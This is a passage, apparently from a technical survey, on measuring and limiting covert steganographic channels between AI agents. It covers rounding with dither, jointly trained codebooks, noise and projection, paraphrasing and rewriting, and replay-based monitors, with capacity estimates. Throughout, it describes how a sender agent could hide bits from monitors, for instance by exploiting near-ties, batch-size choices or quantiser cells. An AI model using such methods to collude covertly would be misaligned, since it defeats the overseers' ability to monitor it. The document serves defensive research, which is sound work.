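The platform can prevent the sender from choosing cells by adding a random shift, called dither, to each number before rounding and subtracting it afterwards. If the shift is equally likely to fall anywhere within one spacing of the quantiser, the rounding error is statistically independent of the vector. The sender can then no longer tell which side of a boundary a number will end up on.

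In dither-based watermarking, the sender knows the shifts, and *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) treats them as a secret key that the receiver needs to read the mark. Here the platform holds the key, and it should draw new shifts for every message and hide them from the sender until the vector arrives. A random rotation like the one in TurboQuant would also make cells hard to target if the platform changed it for each message and kept it secret.

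With dither, the platform can again treat rounding error as noise, and the earlier estimates become reasonable if N is the actual error variance. They are still not strict limits, because the error from dithered scalar rounding is spread evenly between two sharp edges, and even a weak signal sometimes pushes a number past an edge, which reveals the signal's sign. With an error variance of s²/4, a signal of the same power could convey about 310 bits to a receiver that knew the honest content, compared with 52 under Gaussian noise. The strict limit is the Gaussian figure plus about 0.25 bits per number, which is the difference in entropy between a Gaussian error and a uniform one of the same variance. To bring the error closer to a Gaussian, a platform can use dithered quantisers that round groups of numbers together, or add Gaussian noise directly.

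Dither also does nothing about a strong signal. A sender that replaces most of its ordinary content can still approach the quantiser's cap.

### What rounding erases and what it protects

Rounding has opposite effects on a hidden signal, depending on whether the signal moves a number into a different cell. The signal in the Gaussian example is a shift of 6.6% of a standard deviation. With PolyKV's eight values, that shift moves only about 12% of numbers into a different cell, and rounding erases it in the other 88%.

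But rounding also protects the signal that survives it from small differences between machines. The value 0.756 is about a quarter of a standard deviation from the nearest boundary, some 25 times the typical machine error in the example, so these differences will almost never push such a number into another cell. If the receiving agent passes the vector on and the platform rounds it again with the same fixed quantiser, the hidden content also survives that step intact. In a chain of agents that exchange unrounded vectors, the errors would build up with every transfer.

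Adding random signals to vectors and counting how many disappear would measure only the first effect. To measure the second, the auditor has to test signals designed by someone who knows the quantiser. The order of defences also matters, because a second rounding step removes small disturbances added after the first.

### Do messages need discrete steps?

Rounding removes small errors, and this is also the basis of an argument that AI systems will keep using tokens. In an analogue telephone line, every relay amplifies the noise along with the voice. A digital relay reads each incoming pulse as a zero or a one and sends out a clean new pulse, which removes small errors. A language model does something similar whenever it picks a token, because the next step starts from the token's exact embedding, regardless of small errors in the hidden state. A model that feeds its hidden state back in,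 or passes it to another model, has no such step, so its errors may accumulate until the message is useless.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) turns the argument into theorems. Its result for tokens is nearly true by definition: if no error is large enough to change the model's top choice, the chosen tokens stay the same. This applies to a model that always picks the most likely token. When the software draws tokens at random, small errors still change the odds slightly.

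For vectors, they consider M steps with independent errors of variance σ² in each of d dimensions. L is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. The expected squared error at the end is then

dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²)

Zou and colleagues present this as an equality, but since L is a maximum, it is an upper bound. With L = 1.1, the bound after six steps is about 10 times the error of a single step, and after 50 steps it is about 66,000 times. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times, however many steps follow. So the formula does not show that errors must grow without limit. Whether they do depends largely on whether training produces a network that shrinks them.

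They also added noise to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When it reasoned in written tokens, its accuracy on school mathematics held steady under weak noise and dropped sharply as the noise grew. A version trained with a method called Coconut to reason in six hidden-state steps lost accuracy even under weak noise. The comparison is less direct because the noise entered the two versions at different points. On a test of logical planning, the hidden-state version remained fairly stable under noise.

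Other experiments also give mixed results. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a billion-parameter Llama model that mixed written tokens with hidden-state reasoning withstood noise better than Coconut. In *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025), by contrast, noise lowered Coconut's score about as little as that of the paper's own model, which reasons in vectors of standardised length. When the noise reached 15% of the largest value in the hidden state, Coconut fell from 37.4% to 36.3% and the paper's model from 45.9% to 44.7%. Vectors can therefore tolerate a good deal of noise, at least over short chains.

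Critics of the argument point out that a model already passes continuous vectors through dozens of layers before it picks a token. Its defenders answer that the errors in one pass are too small to matter, but become a problem over hundreds of passes in a row. That is plausible, but it is unclear how many passes a system can run before it needs a discrete step. Picking a token also discards the alternatives the model was considering, and a wrong choice is a large error that all later steps must build on, although a written mistake is easy to find and reconsider. On the planning test, the hidden-state version scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%, which suggests that keeping alternatives open can matter more than precision.

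Even if the argument is right, the discrete steps don't have to be words. A codebook of vectors also removes small errors, and its entries need not mean anything to a human. Designers may therefore choose quantised vectors for reliability alone, which would make the bits easy to count but the content no easier to read.

### What low precision costs in accuracy

Kriuk and Ng (2025), in *Q-KVComm*, sent rounded caches between models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When they lowered the target precision from 8 bits to 4, their relevance score fell from 0.743 to 0.707 for questions about Wikipedia passages and from 0.402 to 0.352 for questions that draw on several documents. These scores are weak evidence about accuracy because they measure how closely an answer resembles the question, not whether it is right, and there is no score for an unrounded cache. The sender also passed on a short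 text with key facts, so the receiver may have taken some answers from that text.

Halving the target precision raised their compression only from 5.06 to 6.93 times, when it should have roughly doubled it. Auditors may therefore learn little about how many bits a system actually sends from the precision named in its settings.

Honavar and GVSL (2026), in *QKVShare*, passed Llama-3.1-8B's cache along chains of two to five agents and measured their accuracy on 150 school mathematics problems. Averaged over the four chain lengths, accuracy was 76.5% at 16 bits per number, 74.2% at 8 bits and 75.8% at 4 bits. Each individual score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the results show no clear loss from rounding. They also don't show rounding errors building up steadily along the chain. At 4 bits, accuracy fell from 82.0% with two agents to 69.3% with four, then rose to 76.7% with five.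 Some versions that gave important tokens more bits scored higher in long chains, but they ran on different software.

Research on saving memory has tested lower precisions and newer models. Huang and colleagues tested agents that exchanged text but each stored their own cache in rounded form. At an average of 3 bits, four rounding methods gave Qwen3.8-27B an average accuracy of 77.4 to 80.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 80.0% without rounding. Gemma-4-31B scored 67.1 to 68.4%, compared with 68.5% without rounding. With an older model, Qwen3-32B, the best method scored 48.6% at 4 bits and 45.8% at 2. Zandieh and colleagues report no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5.

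The damage seems to start between 2 and 3 bits. This fits a bound that Huang and colleagues derive for the error in attention's output. The bound is proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1), where b is the number of bits, so the factor is 1/15 at 4 bits, 1/7 at 3 and 1/3 at 2. But they left the latest tokens unrounded, which probably helped, and performance might start to fall at a higher number of bits on a platform that rounded those too. Liu advises measuring a system's performance after compression instead of inferring it from the reconstruction error, since a copy can be numerically accurate about things the receiver doesn't need.

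The precision at which models still work well is far too high for an auditor who wants to limit hidden content. At 3 bits per number, one position of Llama-3.1-8B's cache can hold at most 196,608 bits, about as many as 11,600 tokens. None of these experiments reduced each position to a single codebook entry, so they don't show how well models would work under a cap of 16 bits per position.

If the sender hasn't tampered with a cache, it holds no more information than the tokens it was computed from, so the platform could send only the tokens and let the receiver rebuild the cache. But this would lose much of the speed that made vector messages attractive.

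### Codebooks trained together with the agents

A designer can reduce the loss of accuracy by training the codebook together with the agents. Rounding makes ordinary training difficult because a tiny change in a vector usually leaves the chosen entry the same, which doesn't show which way to adjust the sender. The common solution is to round the vectors sent to the receiver but calculate the sender's adjustments as if no rounding had taken place. Over time, the sender's vectors move towards the entries, and the entries move to where they are most useful to the receiver.

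Joint training often leaves part of a codebook unused, a problem known as codebook collapse, because an entry that no vector selects receives no updates and so tends to stay unselected. If honest messages used only 8,192 of 65,536 entries, all equally often, their entropy would be 13 bits. A perfectly secure scheme could then hide at most 13 bits per vector, although the codebook's cap would still be 16 bits. A monitor that counts how often each entry appears would detect a sender that began to use the remaining entries. Finite scalar quantisation is less prone to collapse because its levels are fixed.

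Training also changes what the entries mean. Suppose the auditor has worked out that one entry usually accompanies reports of late delivery. After more joint training, the agents may use it for something else, and the training objective doesn't require a meaning that people would recognise. If a private signal about supplier B improves the agents' score, training can assign entries to it just as it does to ordinary content. Trained agents might also learn to exploit a quantiser's cells, much as the small networks learned to write on dirty paper.

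The platform can limit these changes by building the codebook from honest vectors and freezing it before training the agents. The entries then stay fixed, but the sender can still learn new ways to choose among them. Whether the codebook is frozen or jointly trained, the auditor should assume that a trained pair of agents can use every bit the quantiser allows.

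## Removing hidden content by rewriting, noise and re-encoding

Besides rounding, the platform can alter a message before the second agent receives it by rewording the report on offer B, adding random noise to a vector, or turning a vector into text and back. It can do any of these without knowing whether the message hides anything. But it has to preserve the ordinary content, because the second agent still needs to learn that offer B meets the specification.

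### A game with two budgets

Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, treated this situation as a game. The sender may change the honest message only up to a limit, its distortion budget, and the defender may then change the result up to a limit of its own. The hiding capacity is the rate at which hidden bits still arrive reliably when both sides play as well as they can:

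C = max min [I(W;Y) − I(W;S)]

As in Costa's theorem, S is the honest content, W is the pattern the sender chooses, and Y is what the receiver gets. The maximum is over the choices the sender's budget allows, and the minimum is over those the defender's budget allows. The defender moves second and may know the sender's method but not the sender's secret key.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography* gives the capacity when the honest message is a long series of fair coin tosses and the sender may change 30% of them. Without a defender, the sender can hide 88 bits per 100 tosses, which is the entropy of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. If the defender may flip 10% of the tosses, 41 bits remain. If it may flip 30%, the sender does best to hide its message in about two thirds of the series, and 7 bits remain. The defender has to flip half the tosses to remove everything, which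 destroys the honest message too. Detection wouldn't help, because the sender can reach these rates without changing the statistics of the tosses.

### Adding noise to a vector

Let D₁ and D₂ be the average squared changes that the sender and the defender may make to each number, and s² the variance of the honest numbers. For Gaussian numbers, Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, restate Moulin and O'Sullivan's capacity formula, which is equivalent to

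C = max over a of ½ log₂(1 + (1 − D₂/A) × (D₁ − (a − 1)²s²)/D₂)

The sender multiplies its content by a and uses the rest of its budget for the hidden signal. A is the variance of the resulting numbers, (2a − 1)s² + D₁. When both budgets are small, a is close to 1 and the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂). With equal budgets, the sender can therefore still send almost half a bit per number, or about 2,000 bits in a vector of 4,096 numbers.

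Cohen and Lapidoth (2024), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, which they first presented in 2000, show why the factor (1 − D₂/A) appears. A defender that only adds noise leaves ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂) even when the budgets are large. It does better to multiply every number by k = 1 − D₂/A first and then add noise with variance kD₂. The total squared error is the same:

(1 − k)²A + kD₂ = D₂

But the signal's power falls by a factor of k² and the noise's power by a factor of only k, so the signal becomes weaker relative to the noise.

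The table applies these results to the 4,096-number vector. The weak signal has D₁ = 0.0044 s², as in the earlier example, and the sender codes around its own content. In the last column, the sender replaces the whole vector with one that imitates the honest distribution. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* shows that the capacity is then the rate-distortion function of the honest content, which here is ½ log₂(s²/D₂) bits per number.

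| Defender's squared error, as a share of s² | Weak signal, noise only | Weak signal, shrinking and noise | Sender replaces the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,080 bits | 1,070 bits | 13,600 bits |
| 10% | 128 bits | 115 bits | 6,800 bits |
| 50% | 26 bits | 13 bits | 2,050 bits |
| 90% | 14 bits | 2 bits | 310 bits |

Without a defender, the weak signal could carry about 11,300 bits, so even a 1% error removes nine tenths of that capacity. Shrinking adds little until the defender is allowed to destroy much of the content. If the sender gives up its ordinary job, a 10% error still leaves more than the 4,866 bits that Llama-3.1-8B could read from one vector.

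The capacity falls to zero only when D₂ reaches (s + √D₁)², which is enough to blank out every vector. Huo and Xiang state a lower threshold, s² + D₁, but the range they give for the variable a leads to Cohen and Lapidoth's threshold of (s + √D₁)².

Cohen and Lapidoth also prove that the capacity is zero for any budgets if the limits apply only on average. Most hidden messages could still get through in that case. For example, a defender with an average limit could blank out a tenth of the messages and leave the rest alone. No code could then deliver every hidden message reliably, but nine tenths of them would arrive. The formula above assumes limits that hold for every message, which is the sensible way to set them.

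Among honest contents with the same variance, Gaussian content lets the sender convey the most hidden information. Cohen and Lapidoth's counterexample is content that takes only the values s and −s. A defender can round every number to the nearer of the two, so the sender has to make large changes to convey anything. If each side's budget is 1% of s², the sender can convey at most 0.08 bits per number, compared with about 0.5 for Gaussian content. A platform whose honest vectors cluster around a few typical values could also reduce hidden information by rounding to those values.

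The game also leaves out the monitor. If both budgets are 10% of s², the sender's best strategy hides about 1,900 bits but raises the variance by 12%, which a monitor that checks the variance would probably notice.

All these figures are calculations for Gaussian numbers, and squared error is only a rough guide to what a language model can tolerate. The reasoning experiments described earlier suggest that models can tolerate some noise, but a designer would have to measure how much the actual receiver can take, then test how much of a noise-resistant hidden signal survives at that level.

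### Projection onto fewer dimensions

Projection keeps some directions of the vector space and discards the rest. If the platform keeps m directions, each with signal power P and noise N, the hidden capacity is

m × ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits

Keeping only 400 of the 4,096 directions reduces the 11,300 bits to about 1,100. If the directions to be kept are known in advance, the sender can put its whole signal in them and hide about 1,400 bits at the same risk of detection.

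Projection works poorly if the honest content is spread evenly across the vector, because the platform then discards 90% of it. With the same error, shrinking the vector and adding noise would leave about 2 bits of the weak signal. Noise affects the whole vector, whereas projection leaves the part it keeps unchanged.

The trade-off improves if honest vectors vary in only about 400 directions. Projecting onto those directions then keeps almost all the ordinary content and removes whatever the sender has put elsewhere, whether or not a monitor would have noticed it. Adding noise of 10% of s² to the remaining directions would cut the 1,400 bits to about 38. The platform can find the directions by analysing a sample of honest vectors, but it also has to check the receiver's performance, because a direction with little variance may still matter to it.

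### Translation into text and back

The platform can also use a trusted model to write out what a vector means, then pass on the text or a new vector computed from it. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden content that gets through can't exceed the information in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, L tokens carry at most 16.97 × L bits, or 5,091 bits for 300 tokens.

That is slightly more than the model could read from an optimised vector, so the limit achieves little by itself. It becomes useful if the text also has to pass as an ordinary answer. The text's entropy is then a better guide to how much it can carry, and at the lowest rate measured for chat models the limit falls to about 200 bits. The platform can also read the message, check it against the offers and paraphrase it.

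Translating cache messages into text would probably lose much of the speed and accuracy they gain over written summaries.

Re-encoding does not necessarily destroy a hidden signal either. In the image experiments described earlier, most of the hidden bits survived conversion into a picture and back. So an auditor should test the actual translator with vectors optimised to control the text it writes.

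### Budgets for meaning

When the message is text, the number of changed words is a poor measure of damage. Replacing "delivery in nine days" with "it will arrive within nine days" changes several words but little of the meaning, while replacing "nine" with "ninety" changes one word and makes the message wrong. Huo and Xiang therefore give each side two limits, one on changes to the symbols and one on changes to the meaning. In their model, every wording has exactly one meaning, the sender chooses a meaning, and a fixed random rule picks the wording. The capacity is again the value of a game, with the mutual information computed on meanings.

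Huo and Xiang show that hiding information in meaning is not always better than ordinary hiding, even though the defender has to preserve the meaning. Grouping many wordings under one meaning lowers the capacity because it leaves the sender fewer choices, while limiting how far the defender may change the meaning raises it. If that limit doesn't restrict the defender at all, hiding in meaning can't have a higher capacity than ordinary hiding. In their rough numerical example with three symbols and two meanings, the capacity ranged from 0.187 to 0.266 bits per symbol, depending on how common each symbol was, compared with 0.211 in the version without meanings.

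The model is hard to apply to real text, where meanings overlap and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between them. Experiments are a better guide for text.

### What paraphrasing removed in 2023

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. The models they used are now several generations old, but the method is still useful. They built the strongest hiding schemes they could, assuming that a model acting alone would do no better, and then tried to remove the hidden messages.

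Two of the schemes adapted watermarking, which marks a text by slightly shifting the model's word probabilities, and ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Four others instructed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hide a message of 4 to 30 bits in an answer, for example through its choice of opening sentence. The models answered 256 general requests from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 mathematics questions from AQUA-RAT.

GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answers. Roger and Greenblatt chose a paraphraser weaker than GPT-4, the sender in most tests, so that it would be less able to read a hidden message and preserve it in the paraphrase. One version of the paraphraser was given only the answer, while another also received the question and kept only the information relevant to it.

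They estimated the capacity from f, the share of n-bit messages that the receiver recovered perfectly:

C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

H(f) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability f. If the receiver recovers half of all 4-bit messages, the estimate is 4 − 1 − 1.95, or 1.05 bits. The formula counts a partly recovered message as a failure, so its estimate is low, but two other methods gave similar results.

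After paraphrasing, almost every scheme conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt summarise as at most 3 bits per kilobyte. Llama-2's answers to the general requests had an average entropy of 783 bits in 1,274 bytes, or about 615 bits per kilobyte, which is about 200 times as much.

The 615 bits and the 3 bits can't be read as a before-and-after measurement, because the first is a theoretical limit for any perfectly secure scheme and the second is a result for the schemes tested, most of which ran on other models. The instructed schemes used messages of at most 30 bits per answer, so the largest cut paraphrasing made to them was from 30 bits to about 2. Schemes close to the entropy limit would probably do worse against a paraphraser, because their receivers need the exact text. A scheme designed to withstand paraphrasing might do better than those tested.

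Even 3 bits per kilobyte may be too much. A 300-token report is about 1.2 to 1.5 kilobytes, so it could carry around 4 bits, enough to identify one of 16 suppliers. A low average can also hide occasional large leaks. If a 30-bit message arrives intact in one answer out of 13 and is lost in the rest, the formula gives only 1.9 bits per answer.

The effect of paraphrasing on quality depended on the task. On the general requests, it reduced the answers' score by 8%, based on how often GPT-4 preferred them to reference answers. On the mathematics questions, the paraphrases that took the question into account kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but the scoring measured only how good the reasoning appeared, not whether the final answer was right. Paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost of an answer at 2023 prices and about 50% to the waiting time.

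A weaker paraphraser also can't replace every choice the sender makes. In Roger and Greenblatt's example of a large prime number in cryptographic code, the paraphraser may identify the number as a possible hiding place but be unable to generate another. It may also be unable to determine whether two steps in a program can safely be swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices where a standard one exists, such as a number from a common library. Later work, including Zhou and May's *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), found that content carried by meaning or structure survives ordinary paraphrasing better than content carried by word choice, although a better-informed paraphraser removes much of it.

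A rewriter can standardise the text instead of paraphrasing it freely. If it always picks the same word from each set of synonyms and the same grammatical form, those choices carry no information. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested such a rewriter on four kinds of word and grammar choice and found that no measurable information got through. Metere works for a company that develops such defences and wrote both the hiding programs and the rewriter, so the result provides little evidence about choices the rewriter doesn't cover.

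### Rewriting every message or only suspicious ones

Since rewriting takes time and lowers quality, a platform may prefer to rewrite only the messages that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, compared this with rewriting every message, using 104 answers written by two 7-billion-parameter models. Each answer had a clean version and three versions with hidden messages, one in the choice of tokens, one in synonyms and one in invisible characters. A small model did the rewriting, and a separate rule deleted invisible characters whether or not the detector had flagged the text.

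The detector combined 17 measurements, such as how predictable the text was to two other models. Dimgba and Williams ran it at a sensitive setting and at a strict one meant to flag about 1% of clean answers.

| Outcome, out of 104 | Every answer treated | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages disrupted | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages disrupted | 103 | 72 | 1 |
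| Invisible-character messages disrupted | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The same rewriter disrupted 103 synonym messages when it treated every answer, but only one when it treated just the answers flagged by the strict detector. The detector's AUC was 0.90 across all three kinds of message but only 0.73 for synonyms.

A better detector would help against these particular messages, but not against well-hidden ones. If the total variation distance between clean and doctored messages is δ, the share of doctored messages a detector flags can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ. With δ = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the platform would rewrite at most 11% of doctored messages. With perfect security (δ = 0), it would rewrite 1%, which is about the share the strict detector flagged for synonyms.

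Flagging messages without altering them is even less effective. In Metere's tests, the default settings flagged every synonym message but delivered them unchanged, so all the hidden bits got through. No hidden bits got through when rewriting was switched on.

Dimgba and Williams also let the sender switch between the token and synonym methods after a failure, while the detector decided which answers to rewrite. Over four rounds with 48 answers, the hidden bits delivered per round rose from 10 to 19, but the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding randomness to the rewriter brought no clear advantage.

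"Disrupted" means only that the receiver failed to recover the whole message. After rewriting, the token decoder still returned some bits, but just under half of them were correct, which is no better than guessing. Another decoder might recover more. The synonym messages were only one to four bits long, so the test doesn't show how rewriting affects longer messages spread over many answers.

Rewriting every message also alters the clean ones. Dimgba and Williams compared rewritten clean answers with the originals in the four-round test and found an average similarity score of 0.96, with a low of about 0.90. The score doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a rewritten report with the wrong delivery time could still score well. For messages such as the report on offer B, the platform should therefore compare prices, dates and part numbers with the original after every rewrite.

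## Checking messages by recomputing them

A monitor that has the sender's model can check whether the model would have produced a message, instead of rewriting the message. It runs the model again on the logged input and compares the result with the message. For a token message, the monitor also needs the seed, the starting number from which the software generates the random numbers it uses to draw tokens.

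### Replaying a token message

Many serving programs draw tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. The software adds a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each token's score zᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which gives each token exactly its softmax probability of being chosen. The seed fixes these numbers, so anyone who has the seed and the scores can work out which token must be chosen.

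In the three-token example, "approve", "reject" and "escalate" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of −0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. Adding these to the scores gives 1.9, 1.8 and 0.5, so an honest agent must write "approve". If it writes "reject" to convey a hidden bit, the monitor detects the deviation, even though "reject" has a probability of 24% and would look normal to anyone without the seed. Perfectly secure schemes also lose their protection, because they imitate the distribution of honest texts, while the monitor can recompute the exact text the seed should have produced.

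The monitor feeds the input and the finished message into the model together and gets the scores at every position in a single pass, so it doesn't have to generate the text again token by token. Each comparison uses the text the sender wrote up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't affect the later comparisons.

Numerical differences still leave some room to hide information. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order often depends on how many requests the processor is handling at once (the batch size). If "reject" had a total of 1.8999 in the example, a rounding difference could decide which word wins, and the monitor would have to accept either one.

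Such near-ties are uncommon. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) replayed texts with the same seed, and over 98% of tokens matched. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed. The responses diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own system.

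### A game about smuggling bits

Rinberg and colleagues were concerned with a thief who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, inside ordinary answers. The same analysis applies to an agent with a secret about suppliers. They define a game with four steps:

1. A referee draws a secret of n random bits and a random seed.
2. The sender, who knows both, writes a response.
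3. The monitor, who knows only the seed, flags the response or lets it pass.
4. If the response passes, the receiver tries to reconstruct the secret and wins only if every bit is right.

A check is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest responses with probability at most α, and no sender and receiver can win with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of winning by guessing. In one version of the game, the receiver also knows the seed.

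To decide what to flag, the monitor estimates how likely each token would have been to win if small Gaussian errors had disturbed the scores. It accepts the tokens whose estimate reaches a threshold. If Aₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, a sender who wants to pass is limited to

hidden bits ≤ Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ|

A position with one acceptable token adds nothing to the sum, a position with two adds 1 bit, and a position with eight adds 3 bits. If a 300-token report has eight positions with two acceptable tokens each, two positions with four each, and only one acceptable token everywhere else, it can hide at most 12 bits.

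Each choice the sender makes changes the text that follows, and so changes the later sets. The bound therefore holds for the average over messages the sender actually writes, and the auditor has to apply this formula to those messages. They may contain more near-ties than honest messages do. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how many near-ties an adversary could create by choosing the prompt.

### What the check left in four models

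Rinberg and colleagues had two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, answer 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. They then calculated how much hidden information the acceptable sets would have allowed, though nobody tried to smuggle any in the experiment.

Their estimate of a token's chances was imperfect, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, it gave about 0.1% of correctly drawn tokens the worst possible rating. The researchers therefore added a second test, which ranks tokens by the model's scores before the random numbers are applied. A token that fails the first test but ranks in the top eight is labelled suspicious and can convey at most 3 bits. The monitor flags a token that fails both tests as dangerous.

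For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this check cut the information a sender could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise have been. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. Inputs of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the check only slightly.

The 200-fold reduction seems to be relative to the raw ceiling of about 17 bits per token, so the remaining 0.5% is a little under 0.09 bits per token. A careful sender would never have used the whole ceiling. Compared with 0.67 bits per token, the lowest rate measured for hiding messages in chat answers, the reduction is only about eightfold. A 300-token report could still hide up to 26 bits instead of 200. The real leak would probably be smaller, because the sender would have to exploit every near-tie perfectly to reach 26 bits.

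The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. The difference matters to a platform that wants to block messages, because a rate of 1% per token would flag an average of three honest tokens in a 300-token report, while 0.01% would flag about one token in every 33 such reports.

### Two choices at one position in fifty

Rinberg and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified case, their Theorem 5.3. Each position has a single acceptable token with probability 1 − p, and q acceptable tokens with probability p. The limit is

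(p + δ) × log₂ q bits per token

where δ is a small safety margin. The researchers suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2 as rough values from their experiments. Leaving out the margin, the limit is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits per token, or 6 bits for a 300-token report.

The theorem assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed, that the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, and that the sender has time to try only a limited number of alternatives. Otherwise the sender could search for a wording with unusually many near-ties. The chance that at least a share p′ of the positions in a given text of k tokens are ambiguous is at most

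e^(−kD), with D = p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Here D is the divergence between two coins, as in Cachin's criterion. The chance that the share of near-ties is 5% instead of 2% is at most 0.8% in a text of 300 tokens and less than one in 10²¹ in a text of 3,000. The guarantee is therefore very strong for long messages, but a sender that can try a thousand versions of a 300-token report may well find one with 15 near-ties.

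The paper's Theorem 5.2 makes stricter assumptions and should give a smaller limit, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values. The proof treats a position without a choice as a transmission error, although such a position conveys nothing. With two symbols, this describes a channel that is wrong 98% of the time, which a receiver could read almost perfectly by reversing every symbol. An auditor should therefore not use this formula.

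### For vectors, the tolerance sets the capacity

The monitor can recompute a vector message in the same way, and it doesn't need a seed if it has the tokens the sender has already drawn. But small numerical differences change nearly every number in a vector, compared with only a few tokens, so the monitor has to tolerate some deviation. The sender can hide a signal within that tolerance.

In the Gaussian example, a 4,096-number vector could hide 11,300 bits because the monitor knew only the variance of honest numbers, s². A monitor that recomputes the vector predicts the honest content almost perfectly, and its only prediction error is numerical noise. Suppose this noise has a variance of s²/10,000 for both the monitor and the receiver. The same limit of 0.02 nats then allows a signal with only 0.0044 times the power of the noise:

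4,096 × ½ log₂(1 + 0.0044) ≈ 13 bits

Recomputation thus cuts the 11,300 bits back to about 13. The sender also can't make room for hidden information by scaling down its ordinary content, because the monitor would detect the missing part.

This result holds only if the monitor's estimate of the noise is accurate enough to test for a slight excess. A simpler monitor accepts every vector within a fixed distance of the recomputed one, so the sender can hide information in any change up to that distance. The table shows how many bits the sender can hide when the receiver's noise is still 1% of the typical size of a number in an unaltered vector.

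| Largest signal the monitor accepts, relative to an honest number | Hidden bits per vector |
|---|---|
| 0.066% | 13 |
| 0.5% | 660 |
| 1% | 2,050 |
| 2% | 4,750 |
| 5% | 9,600 |

Deviations of several per cent can occur without any tampering. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that major updates to the libraries that do a model's arithmetic changed its hidden states by 1 to 5%. If a monitor ran an older version and widened its tolerance to allow for these changes, it would lose most of the benefit of recomputation.

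### How small the tolerance can be

The tolerance can be zero if the platform records enough about the original run. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results when the processor type, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size were all the same, even if the other requests in the batch had different content. Results still varied for some models with weights compressed to integers, because one program added partial results in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary CPU, so the monitor doesn't need the same hardware. The emulator can run a complete pass of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

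Another approach is to make the results independent of the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) reports tests of 1,316 configurations in which 52.59% of generated texts agreed under ordinary batching and 100% agreed when the software kept the shape of the batch fixed. Exact repeatability used to be slow, but it is getting faster. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the results of two large models independent of the batch while taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. The built-in repeatable modes of the same serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on three generations of processors for a model's linear layers, which do much of its arithmetic.

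Exact replay also removes the ambiguity caused by near-ties between tokens. But the sender must not control the recorded settings. If it could choose among 64 batch sizes that each led to different rounding, its choice could convey up to 6 bits per pass to a receiver able to detect those tiny differences.

Once the monitor has recomputed a vector, the platform can also deliver the monitor's copy and discard the sender's. Changes the sender made to the numbers then never reach the receiver, whatever the tolerance.

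### Fingerprints, signatures and watermarks

Comparing the full vectors requires the platform to store or transmit every one. Karvonen and colleagues propose a shorter record, called Activation-DiFR. The sender's server multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix to reduce it to a fingerprint of a few numbers. The monitor does the same with the recomputed state and measures the distance between the fingerprints. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances between vectors.

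The method is good at detecting a server that has secretly switched to a cheaper version of the model. It needed only two tokens to recognise weights rounded to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, whereas comparing the tokens themselves took about 300. Detecting a cache rounded to 8 bits took fingerprints of less than half a byte per token when the server and monitor used the same type of processor. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on different processors, it took about 7 bytes to reach an AUC of 0.999.

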